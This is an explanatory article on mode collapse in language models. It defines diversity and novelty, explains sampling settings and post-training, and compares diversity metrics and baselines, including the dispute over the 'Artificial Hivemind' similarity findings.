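# Measuring and Eliciting Novelty in Language Model Outputs

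## What diversity, novelty and mode collapse mean

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The versions most people use, such as ChatGPT and Claude, have been trained further to behave as helpful assistants. When people ask one of these assistants the same open question many times, its answers tend to concentrate on one or a few possibilities, even though many others would be valid. Researchers call this *mode collapse*. It matters most to people who use a model for variety, such as a scientist looking for hypotheses or an engineer looking for ways a system might fail.

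*Diversity* is how much the outputs in a set differ from one another. *Novelty* is how far one output differs from a stated reference set, which could be earlier outputs, human answers or the published literature. Low diversity is also called *homogeneity*, and it can occur within one model's outputs or between the outputs of different models.

### Every answer is a sample

A language model holds no fixed answer to a question. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The network gives each word a score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function known as softmax turns the scores *u* into probabilities:

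p(word i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

"All" gets 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. The program draws one word at random in those proportions, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again, until it draws a token that marks the end. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. So the model also defines a distribution over complete answers, and a user sees one draw from it.

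A user can learn almost nothing about the shape of that distribution from a single draw. Someone who asks once for a random number between 1 and 10 and gets 7 has no reason to suspect that 7 is an unusually likely answer. GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time when asked repeatedly, according to Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*.

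Two settings change how the program draws. The program divides every score by the *temperature*, written τ, before the softmax. Values below 1 widen the gaps between scores, so the most likely tokens gain probability, and as τ approaches 0 the program picks the top token every time. Values above 1 flatten the distribution. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9 in the four-word example, "all" and "the" together reach only 77%, so the program also keeps "your" and discards "that".

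| Setting | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | .95 | .05 | 0 | 0 |
| τ = 0.5 | .59 | .32 | .07 | .02 |
| τ = 1 (unchanged) | .44 | .33 | .15 | .08 |
| τ = 10 | .27 | .26 | .24 | .23 |
| τ = 1, top-p = 0.9 | .48 | .36 | .16 | 0 |

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) made the case for cutting off the tail in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which introduced top-p under the name nucleus sampling. A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense at a given point. Each is very improbable, but together they are probable enough that the program soon draws one, and the text then continues from that mistake. Holtzman and colleagues had the 2019 model GPT-2 continue a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Unrestricted sampling produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros", while searching for the most probable continuation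 produced the name of a Mexican university over and over.

Temperature never changes the order of the candidate tokens, so the most likely token at τ = 1 is still the most likely at τ = 10. A high temperature moves probability to nonsense as well as to good alternatives. Temperature also works one token at a time, whereas a reader cares about whole answers. A model could spread its probability evenly over "big", "large" and "huge" and still tell the same story every time. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, treats the diversity of token predictions and the diversity of finished outputs as separate quantities.

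### From base model to assistant

A *base model* has learned only to predict text, usually from a very large collection of web pages and other documents. Any further training is called *post-training* and usually has three stages.

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers train the model on example prompts paired with the responses it should give. In *preference optimization*, they train it on judgments of which of two responses is better. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model that predicts these judgments, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the judged pairs without a reward model. The last stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, receives scores for them and shifts towards those that scored well. This stage often uses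 tasks with checkable results. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a version that replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models in which both the reasoning model and the instruction-following model were trained in this order. Authors draw the boundaries between stages differently. Jurafsky and Martin group everything after supervised fine-tuning as "alignment", and RLHF is itself a form of reinforcement learning. Researchers have to measure which stage removes variety, and the answer may differ between models.

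### A varied pool with nothing new in it

Suppose someone asks language models for uses of an old brick and compares the answers with a list written by a hundred people. One model returns doorstop, bookend, paperweight, garden edging and step. These answers differ from one another, so the pool is diverse, but all five are on the list, so none is novel. A second model, asked five times, returns "grind it up for red pigment" each time. That use isn't on the list, so all five answers are novel relative to it, but the pool isn't diverse because it contains only one idea.

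Novelty also depends on the reference set. If the set includes the model's own earlier outputs, only the first pigment answer in the second pool is new. "Crush it to make paint" shares few words with that answer but adds no idea. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that diversity is meaningful only once people have said which differences matter to them, because outputs can have a broad vocabulary and still convey the same thing.

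Much as in the pigment example, real models can produce lists that each look varied but resemble one another. The Divergent Association Task asks for a list of words as unrelated to one another as possible, and a person who reads a single list containing "quasar" and "xylophone" may well find it inventive. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports that, across six models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families, a model's ten most frequent words made up on average about a quarter of its output on the task. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the thirty most common words in all three families.

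Ordinary quality checks miss mode collapse because they score outputs one at a time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that collapsed outputs are often good by the developers' standards, so average scores can rise while variety disappears. Detecting that loss requires a measure computed over a set of outputs.

### Why random text is new but not creative

Novelty and diversity are easy to get if nothing else matters. A random string of forty letters is almost certainly new, because there are about 4 × 10⁵⁶ possible ones. A thousand such strings would also make a very diverse set, but none of them would be useful to someone who asked for ideas.

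Psychologists deal with this case by requiring a creative product to be both original and effective, a definition that Kim and Runco describe as widely accepted in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) uses a meaningless string of letters as its example of something new but worthless, and traces the idea to Kant's remark that "there can be original nonsense".

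Some philosophers reject the second condition. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird would call an elaborate torture device creative even if it failed at its own purpose by killing its victims too quickly to torture them. Berys Gaut takes a middle position in which a creative thing has to be good of its kind, whether or not the kind is a good one. Gaut's version is probably enough for judging model outputs, since the prompt normally fixes the kind. A proposed experiment has to be something a laboratory could run, and a poem has to work as a poem. Somebody still has to judge whether the output is good, which is harder. Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, points out that values are difficult to state clearly, change over time and differ between groups.

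Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, adds surprise to the list of requirements and distinguishes two kinds of newness. An idea is *psychologically* creative (P-creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and *historically* creative (H-creative) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. In her example, a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The remark is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had already made the comparison. Boden would give the girl less credit if an adult had steered the conversation towards non-literal speech and already mentioned knitting.

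The distinction applies imperfectly to language models. A model's nearest equivalent to a person's past is its training text, which may well include *Macbeth*, and the prompt corresponds to the adult's hints. Whether a model can get beyond its training text is a question about P-creativity. Someone deciding whether to publish a model's hypothesis is asking about H-creativity, and would compare the hypothesis with the literature regardless of what the model was trained on.

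Boden also points out that a computer could combine pairs of concepts at random forever, but that a combination has value only if some intelligible link connects its parts, as the idea of mending connects sleep with knitting. Raising the temperature alone is a poor way to pursue variety for the same reason. The additional outputs are different, but past some point they lack these links.

### How the term reached language models

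"Mode collapse" first described a fault in generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of model used mostly for images, in which the model learned to produce a few types of picture and neglected the rest of its training data. A mode is a peak in a distribution. The term spread to language models largely through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, who was then working at Conjecture. The post and the models it discusses are now dated, but later work still uses its vocabulary.

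Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model almost always replied that there was no one answer, often giving individual tokens more than 99% probability. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci gave a fairly flat distribution with a slight bump at 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent. When Janus rewrote sentences in the middle of an answer and let the model continue, it often returned to the same ending.

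These demonstrations used a handful of prompts, and Janus suspected that OpenAI had not even built the tuned model from davinci. Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002 and added a correction at the top of *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The behaviour was real even though the explanation was wrong, which is a good reason to define mode collapse by what the outputs look like. Some definitions still include a cause. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), for instance, describes mode collapse as the result of training that maximises expected reward and so takes probability away from answers that would have scored about as well.

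Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran the first controlled test of the RLHF explanation in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, published at ICLR 2024. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts and compared the version after supervised fine-tuning with the version after RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1 and scored how much the summaries differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted one another. RLHF sharply reduced diversity in wording and meaning but made no meaningful difference on the contradiction measure.

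People often cite the paper for more than it found. On a second task, general instruction following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity in their initial experiments, and they suspected that their measures suited short texts better than long ones. Their baseline had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison leaves out any diversity lost at that stage. They also strengthened the penalty that keeps the RLHF model close to that baseline, expecting to recover some diversity, but diversity fell further.

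*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) studied mode collapse at a much larger scale, using 1.1 million poems generated by 16 open-weight models across 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and poems from the Ministral family opened with "in twilight's hush" 16.8% of the time. Yet even the model with the narrowest range rhymed 3,794 different words. The models could produce many rhymes but relied heavily on a few. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for between 31% and 50% of all rhyme occurrences, depending on the model, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. This comparison somewhat favors the humans, because the collection holds only 1,442 poems, all by published poets, and this share tends to grow with the size of the corpus. Still, the results give good reason to think of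 mode collapse as heavy reliance on a few choices, with the others still available at low probability.

### When sameness is correct

If a question has one right answer, a model should give it every time. Holtzman and colleagues distinguish *directed* generation, such as translation, where the input tightly limits the output, from *open-ended* generation, such as continuing a story. Repetition is a smaller problem in directed generation. The clearest result in the study by Kirk and colleagues is for summarisation, which Holtzman and colleagues count as directed, so losing variety there may do little harm.

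Varied attempts can help even when a problem has only one right answer. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time. Sixteen independent attempts will include at least one correct solution about 97% of the time, and someone who can check solutions can then pick it out. If all sixteen attempts are copies of the first, the chance of having a correct solution stays at 20%.

When a prompt has many valid answers, Hu and colleagues suggest asking which distribution a model produces and which one it ought to match. The target is seldom the most diverse distribution possible. Sometimes the prompt specifies the target. For example, a simulated coin that lands heads 70% of the time should come up heads in about 70% of samples, but models can state that figure correctly and still fail to sample accordingly. For a survey question about politics, the natural target is the spread of opinion in the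 population concerned, and nearly identical replies would falsely suggest a consensus. For a story or a book recommendation, someone has to choose the reference distribution, and reasonable people may choose differently.

Repetitive outputs do the most harm when a model is used to search for something nobody has thought of yet. For example, a team that uses a model to write prompts that might make another system fail gains very little from the hundredth variation on one attack. If 900 of 1,000 prompts follow the same pattern, only 100 are left to test for every other kind of failure.

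## Measuring how varied a set of outputs is

To measure how varied a model's outputs are, a researcher chooses prompts with many valid answers, fixes the sampling settings, draws enough samples, and decides what counts as the same answer. The researcher then computes more than one metric and reports quality alongside diversity. Each choice can change the result, so two papers can reach different conclusions about the same model's diversity.

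### Prompts, settings and samples

The prompts have to leave room for variety. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 prompts of four kinds: random choices (roll an imaginary 20-sided die), facts with many correct answers (name a capital city in Africa), creative writing, and matters of opinion. They also used GPT-4o to select 1,000 users' ChatGPT requests that allow varied answers. When they labelled 100 requests by hand, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs on 85%.

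Prompts can also make outputs similar by accident. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed instructions such as "write in bullet points" before comparing 18 models, because every model that followed them would have produced the same layout.

Temperature and top-p directly change variety, so every model in a comparison needs the same values. Zhang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, and Qiu and colleagues at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras used temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95 in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Scores from these papers are therefore not fairly comparable with one another.

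The count of different answers grows with the number of samples, because small samples often miss rare answers. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in 10 samples and a 79% chance in 30. Comparing two models by this count therefore requires the same number of samples from each. Zhang and colleagues drew 10 per prompt, Karouzos and colleagues drew 16, and Qiu and colleagues kept 30 after discarding irrelevant or incomplete answers.

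Researchers usually score the answers to each prompt as a separate set and then average over prompts. Pooling answers across prompts would count the difference between a joke and a car recommendation as diversity. The number of prompts limits how reliable the average is, because a thousand answers to one prompt give a precise score for that prompt but almost no information about others. Qiu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty from their choice of prompts by resampling their 279 prompts 10,000 times and recalculating the results each time.

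### Counting different answers

The most direct method is to label each answer with the idea it contains and count the labels. Suppose a model gives ten uses for an old brick: "doorstop" eight times, "bookend" once and "red pigment" once. The count is 3, although someone who asks once will probably get "doorstop". An *effective number* corrects for this imbalance. It is the number of equally common answers that would give the same diversity. If pᵢ is the share of answers with label i, two common versions are:

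effective number from entropy = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

inverse Simpson number = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

If three answers have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.639, and exp(0.639) is 1.9. The inverse Simpson number is 1 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 1.5. It is lower because common answers dominate the sum of squared shares, which is the chance that two random draws give the same answer.

Ecologists use the same formulas to count species. The plain count and both effective numbers belong to one family, the Hill numbers, which differ only in a setting q:

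Hill number of order q = (Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

Order 0 is the plain count, and order 2 is the inverse Simpson number. As the order q approaches 1, the formula approaches the entropy version. Higher orders give rare answers less weight. A team looking for rare failures should also report the plain count, since the single "red pigment" is the kind of answer it hopes to find.

All of these numbers depend on the labels. Someone who labels both doorstops and bookends "heavy objects" gets a count of 2 from the same ten answers. The formulas also treat every pair of labels as equally different, so a doorstop and a bookend count as no more alike than a doorstop and red pigment.

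Zhang and colleagues label two answers *functionally equivalent* unless a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer. They judged 1,100 pairs of answers by hand, trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them and kept 100 for testing. To sort a set of answers into equivalence classes, their program compares each new answer with a random member of each existing class. The answer joins the first class that matches, or starts a new one if none does. The metric distinctₖ is the number of classes among k answers.

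The classifier makes a lot of mistakes. The paper gives its accuracy on the test pairs as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. The number of classes can also depend on the order of the answers, because the program stops at the first match.

For a human comparison, eight of the researchers each answered the 100 handwritten prompts. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers the paper prints. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that each person would probably name the same car if asked again. Their baseline compares one model with a group of people, which is the right comparison only if the model is supposed to answer like a group.

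They also combine variety and quality in a single score. It assumes that a user who has read one answer asks for another with probability r, which they set to 0.8, and that a repeated answer is worth nothing:

utilityₖ = (1 − r)/(1 − rᵏ) × Σᵢ rⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the quality of the i-th answer on a scale from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if its class has not appeared before and 0 otherwise. Ten copies of a perfect answer have a utility of 2.2 out of 10. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the 20 models tested, gave the most distinct answers, 6.7 out of 10 on average, but its utility was only 2.8. Gemma 2 2B gave 5.7 distinct answers and had the highest utility, 4.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8 distinct answers and had a utility of 2.4. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the results show that counting distinct answers can be very misleading when many of them are poor.

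### Comparing words

Labelling takes work, so many researchers compute diversity directly from the text. The oldest common metric, distinct-n, uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. It divides the number of different n-grams in a set, N, by the total number, C:

distinct-n = N / C

"The dog saw the cat" contains five words, four of them different, so its distinct-1 score is 0.8. A set with two copies of the sentence scores 0.4.

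Longer texts get lower scores even when their vocabulary is just as rich, because every extra word adds to C but only a new word adds to N. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). It divides N by the number of different words that C random draws from a vocabulary of size V would be expected to contain:

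EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

With a vocabulary of 30,522 words, 100 random draws would contain almost 100 different words, so the correction makes little difference. For 30,000 draws, the expected number of different words is about 19,100, and EAD divides by that instead of by 30,000.

Liu and colleagues compared distinct-n and EAD with human ratings of ten dialogue systems. On one dataset, the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.42 for distinct-n and 0.62 for EAD, but on the other the two were close, at 0.62 and 0.65. EAD assumes that every word is equally likely, which is never true of real language, and its scores still fell as text from Twitter got longer.

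Neither metric takes meaning into account. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives an example in which someone asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. The replies "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful" share almost no words but all give the same answer.

### Comparing meanings

An embedding model turns each text into a vector, so that texts with related content point in similar directions. The usual diversity metric takes the cosine of the angle between two vectors, subtracts it from 1 and averages over all pairs of the K answers:

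mean pairwise distance = 2/(K(K − 1)) × Σᵢ<ⱼ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

Averaging the dissimilarity between pairs of outputs needs no labels. However, *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) points out that this average becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If a large set contains m equally frequent answers that are completely dissimilar, the average is about 1 − 1/m. Doubling m from 2 to 4 raises the average from 0.5 to 0.75, while doubling it from 20 to 40 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.975.

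Friedman and Dieng propose an effective number that takes partial similarity into account. The calculation starts from a table of the similarities between all n outputs, in which each output has similarity 1 with itself. Dividing the table by n and finding its eigenvalues, λ, gives n numbers that add up to 1. They play the part that shares play in the entropy formula:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

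For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. A similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of exp(0.325), or 1.38. Two identical outputs score 1, and two with nothing in common score 2. If every similarity is 0 or 1, the Vendi Score equals the entropy-based effective number, so the ten brick answers again score 1.9. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other Hill numbers.

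The formula requires a similarity matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Cosine similarity between embeddings always meets this condition, but similarity ratings from a human or a language model may not.

A more serious problem is that the score depends on which texts the similarity measure rates as similar. Answers to the same prompt share a topic, and this strongly raises their embedding similarity. Qiu and colleagues found an average similarity of about 0.82 between different models' answers to the same prompt. Ten outputs with a pairwise similarity of 0.8 get a Vendi Score of only 2.4, even if a reader would count ten separate ideas. To interpret such a score, a researcher needs to know what similarity to expect from texts on the same topic, which the next section covers.

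Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how far apart the topics were, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Several measures did better than mean pairwise distance, which they advise against. They recommend Graph Entropy first, which is computed from a network that links the embeddings, and then the Vendi Score. Their natural text consisted of single sentences from Wikipedia, so the ranking may not carry over to sixteen long answers to one prompt. Results also depended on the embedding model, and mean pairwise distance detected evenness poorly with one model but well with another.

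Contradiction scores use a classifier trained for natural language inference. Given two texts, it estimates the probability that the first implies the second, that the first contradicts the second, or that neither holds. One simple version averages over all ordered pairs of answers:

contradiction score = mean of P(contradiction) − P(implication)

Karouzos and colleagues use a scale on which scores above 1 mean that contradictions outweigh implications. Such scores suit questions on which people take opposing positions, but they work poorly for brainstorming, where ideas can differ without contradicting each other. Using a brick as a doorstop, for example, doesn't contradict grinding it into pigment. A high score can also come from an inconsistent model. When one of the Olmo 3 models kept contradicting itself on contested topics, Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was expressing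 several viewpoints or was incoherent.

### Why the metrics disagree

Tevet and Berant separated the *form* of a set of answers, meaning how they are worded, from their *content*. In one test, crowdworkers wrote five answers to a prompt, making their content as different as possible, then picked one and rephrased it five times. Across three tasks, distinct-n correlated at only 0.33 to 0.57 with whether a set was varied in content, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 for the best embedding metric and 0.63 to 0.85 for human raters. Distinct-n correlated more strongly with sampling temperature, at 0.76 to 0.91, so Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes form. The models in these experiments are long out of date, but the distinction between form and content still explains many conflicting results.

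Form and content can even move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues had Olmo 3 models write 16 stories for each prompt. Between the base model and the final reasoning model, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi Score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The stories had become much more alike in content, but someone looking only at EAD would have concluded that post-training made them much more varied. Some of the rise in EAD may have come from less repetition inside each story, since EAD penalises phrases repeated within a story as well as between stories.

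The broadest current evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues, who compared answers on 25 metrics covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. To check the metrics, they first had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form, with three annotators per pair. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning but not significantly with those of form. A metric that embeds each sentence separately, matches it to the closest sentence in the other answer and averages the similarities correlated at 0.61 with the ratings of meaning. The size of that gap is uncertain with only 90 pairs, and the annotators agreed only moderately about meaning.

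A single embedding can miss a factual difference between two answers. In one pair, both answers explained what a linear graph is, and their embedding similarity was 0.85. But one wrongly stated that every point in such a graph has two connections, which describes a closed loop and contradicts the answer's own example. The annotators rated the pair 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

To find out whether different models resemble one another, Qiu and colleagues compared three average distances: between answers from the same model (D_intra), between answers from different models (D_inter), and between random pairs drawn across all prompts and models (D_random):

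N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

A value of 1 means that two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 means that they differ as much as random pairs do. Embeddings gave 0.905, the highest of the 25 values. BLEU, which measures overlapping runs of words, gave 0.341. Formulaic closing lines, such as an offer to answer more questions, gave 0.101. The models' outputs were mostly similar in meaning but different in wording, and each model tended to end its answers in its own way.

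Whether models appear to be growing more alike also depends on the metric. Across 15 open-weight models released from 2024 to 2026, embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, but the distance based on matched sentences rose by 9.6%. The trend within individual models was clearer. Of the 22 metrics that changed significantly, 17 showed answers from the same model becoming more alike. Similarity between models and repetition within a model therefore need to be measured separately. The researchers couldn't hold model size and design constant across years, so the cause of these trends is unclear.

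### Diversity among good answers

Bad answers can score well on every metric above except utilityₖ, as long as they differ. In pilot tests, by contrast, Tevet and Berant found that human raters marked down varied sets when the answers were poor, so they told later raters to ignore quality. They also found that people struggled to judge sets of more than ten answers.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured diversity only among outputs that pass a quality check. They used Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models and post-trained versions of them. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 prompts that described the input but left open what the program should do with it. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two valid programs counted as the same if their results matched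 on every test. In its simplest form, the score for K outputs is:

effective semantic diversity = (number of different valid outputs) / K

Preference-tuned models (DPO or reinforcement learning) were less diverse than models with only supervised fine-tuning when measured by embedding distance, but more diverse when measured by effective semantic diversity. The gain in effective semantic diversity was large for reinforcement learning, while DPO on its own showed no clear difference from supervised fine-tuning on this task. The researchers found the same reversal with 100 creative-writing prompts, for which a language model judged both quality and similarity.

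The preference-tuned models scored higher because more of their programs worked. Among valid programs alone, Shypula and colleagues found that these models repeated themselves more than the fine-tuned ones. For example, if one model writes 8 valid programs out of 32, all different, and another writes 28, of which 14 are different, the second repeats itself more but still produces more distinct working programs.

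For programs, Shypula and colleagues also defined a pairwise score, the share of pairs that differ. It counts a valid program and an invalid one as different, so 16 copies of one working program mixed with 16 failures would score 0.52, while the simple count would give 1/32, or 0.03. The creative-writing version avoids this by multiplying the difference between two stories by the quality of both, so the reversal doesn't depend only on counting valid and invalid outputs as different.

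These results show that preference tuning can make good outputs more concentrated while still giving a user more different good outputs from the same number of attempts, so it does not always leave users with less variety. A report should therefore give the share of valid outputs, the number of different valid outputs, and the diversity among them. Karouzos and colleagues similarly separate correct from incorrect answers in Olmo 3, which matters for identifying where in training variety is lost.

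A concentrated model's advantage may shrink for someone who draws thousands of samples and can check them with little effort, because the extra samples will mostly be repeats. Shypula and colleagues used 32 samples per prompt, so they did not test this case.

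## Choosing a baseline for similarity

An average embedding similarity of 0.8 doesn't by itself show that a model is repeating itself, because answers to one prompt share a topic and usually a format. A researcher needs to compare it with the *null distribution*, the distribution of scores to expect from answers that aren't unusually alike. The choice of null can make the same scores look extraordinary or fairly ordinary, and is central to a dispute over a 2025 paper on sameness in language models.

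### The Artificial Hivemind figures

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4 models. For 100 of these, they drew 50 responses from each model they tested and compared them using embeddings. They reported that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give strikingly similar answers.

"Artificial Hivemind" measured repetition by averaging the similarity of all pairs among one model's 50 responses to a request. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The paper also pooled the 1,250 responses that 25 models gave to each request and counted how many models had written the 50 most similar ones. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from a single model, but on average they came from about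 8.

The paper's main illustration is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". Jiang and colleagues wrote that responses from 25 models formed "just two primary clusters", a dominant one comparing time to a river and a secondary one comparing it to a weaver. They warned that repeated exposure to similar outputs could make human thought more uniform.

That warning depends on models being less varied than the people whose writing they might replace, but the paper contains no human answers to the same prompts. It compares its similarity scores only with the scores for answers to different prompts.

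### Answers to the same prompt are already similar

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) tested that reference point on responses from 43 of the original models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared. Answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. One such pair might be an advertisement for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. A similarity of 0.8 looks extreme compared with such pairs, but any two answers to the same prompt that stay on topic would score far above 0.11.

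Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a metaphor about a river and one about a thief who steals hours. They found these pairs in two ways. For 50 prompts, an algorithm grouped the responses by their embeddings, and they compared responses from different groups. For 15 of the prompts, the language model Claude Fable 5 assigned each of 100 responses per prompt to one core idea, without using embeddings.

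| Pairs compared | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different groups (embeddings) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs (original paper) | – | 81% | 61% |

A pair with two different ideas can therefore score above 0.8. For the median prompt, a randomly chosen pair that shared an idea had about a 73% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Chance alone would give 50%.

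Some of the original effect remains. The original paper's pairs exceed a similarity of 0.8 about twice as often as pairs from different groups, and about three times as often as pairs with different labels. These ratios are rough because the original paper's 61% figure comes from responses generated with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the original figures for ordinary sampling are at least as high.

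The remaining gap confirms that models repeat ideas, but not that they do so unusually often. Some of the original pairs share an idea, while the stricter null excludes all such pairs, so the original pairs will tend to score higher whenever any idea comes up more than once. Fifty people answering the same prompt would repeat some ideas too, so a comparison with people is needed to show that models repeat ideas unusually often.

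The stricter null could also hide some sameness, because it consists of model responses. If models share a writing style, it also raises the similarity between responses with different ideas. Style adds almost nothing when the topics differ. Two answers to unrelated prompts score about 0.11 whether they come from the same model or different ones. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that, without human answers, they can't tell how much style adds within a topic.

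The expected score also varies by prompt. Across the 50 prompts, the typical similarity between responses from different groups ranged from 0.26 to 0.90. An average of 0.7 would suggest heavy repetition on a prompt where 0.26 is typical, but it would be unusually low where 0.90 is typical. Each prompt therefore needs its own baseline.

Without a baseline, similarity can rank prompts in the wrong order. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 9,000 metaphors on twelve topics from 15 mostly newer models, and had Claude Fable 5 label the ideas in 100 responses per topic. The most common idea accounted for about 41% of the metaphors about love and 24% of those about silence. The metaphors about love were therefore more repetitive, but their average similarity was lower, at 0.62 compared with 0.66 for silence.

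The same problem affects the index from Qiu and colleagues described in the previous section, which gave 0.905 for embeddings. Its zero point is the distance between random pairs drawn across all prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that this distance is 0.9, the distance between models is 0.2 and the distance within a model is 0.1. The index is then (0.9 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.88. If different ideas on the same prompt are only 0.3 apart and the researcher uses that as the zero point, the index falls to (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 − 0.1), or 0.5. Much of a high value can therefore come from the shared topic.

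Jiang and colleagues have since changed how they describe their reference point. The October 2025 text introduced the comparison with unrelated prompts with the phrase "As a baseline". A second version, dated 6 October 2026, calls it "not a matched baseline". The critique is dated a week earlier, 29 September 2026, but the dates alone don't show why the wording changed. Anyone quoting the paper should say which version they are using.

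### What the models compared time to

The claim about two clusters concerns ideas, so Schaeffer and colleagues tested it by having Claude Fable 5 record what each response compared time to. They did this for 750 responses from their own 15 models and 2,150 that Jiang and colleagues had shared. The percentages below add up to more than 100% where responses offer several metaphors.

| Time compared to | 15 mostly newer models | 43 original models |
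|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |

Both sets have one dominant comparison and a long tail of rare ones, with 37 different comparisons in the newer set and 144 in the original. The weaver is a small part of that tail. The labels seem consistent. A separate run of the labelling model, which saw only the text, chose the same main comparison for 100 of 100 responses from the newer set and 96 of 100 from the original. These checks used only language models, although a reader can easily see whether a response mentions a river.

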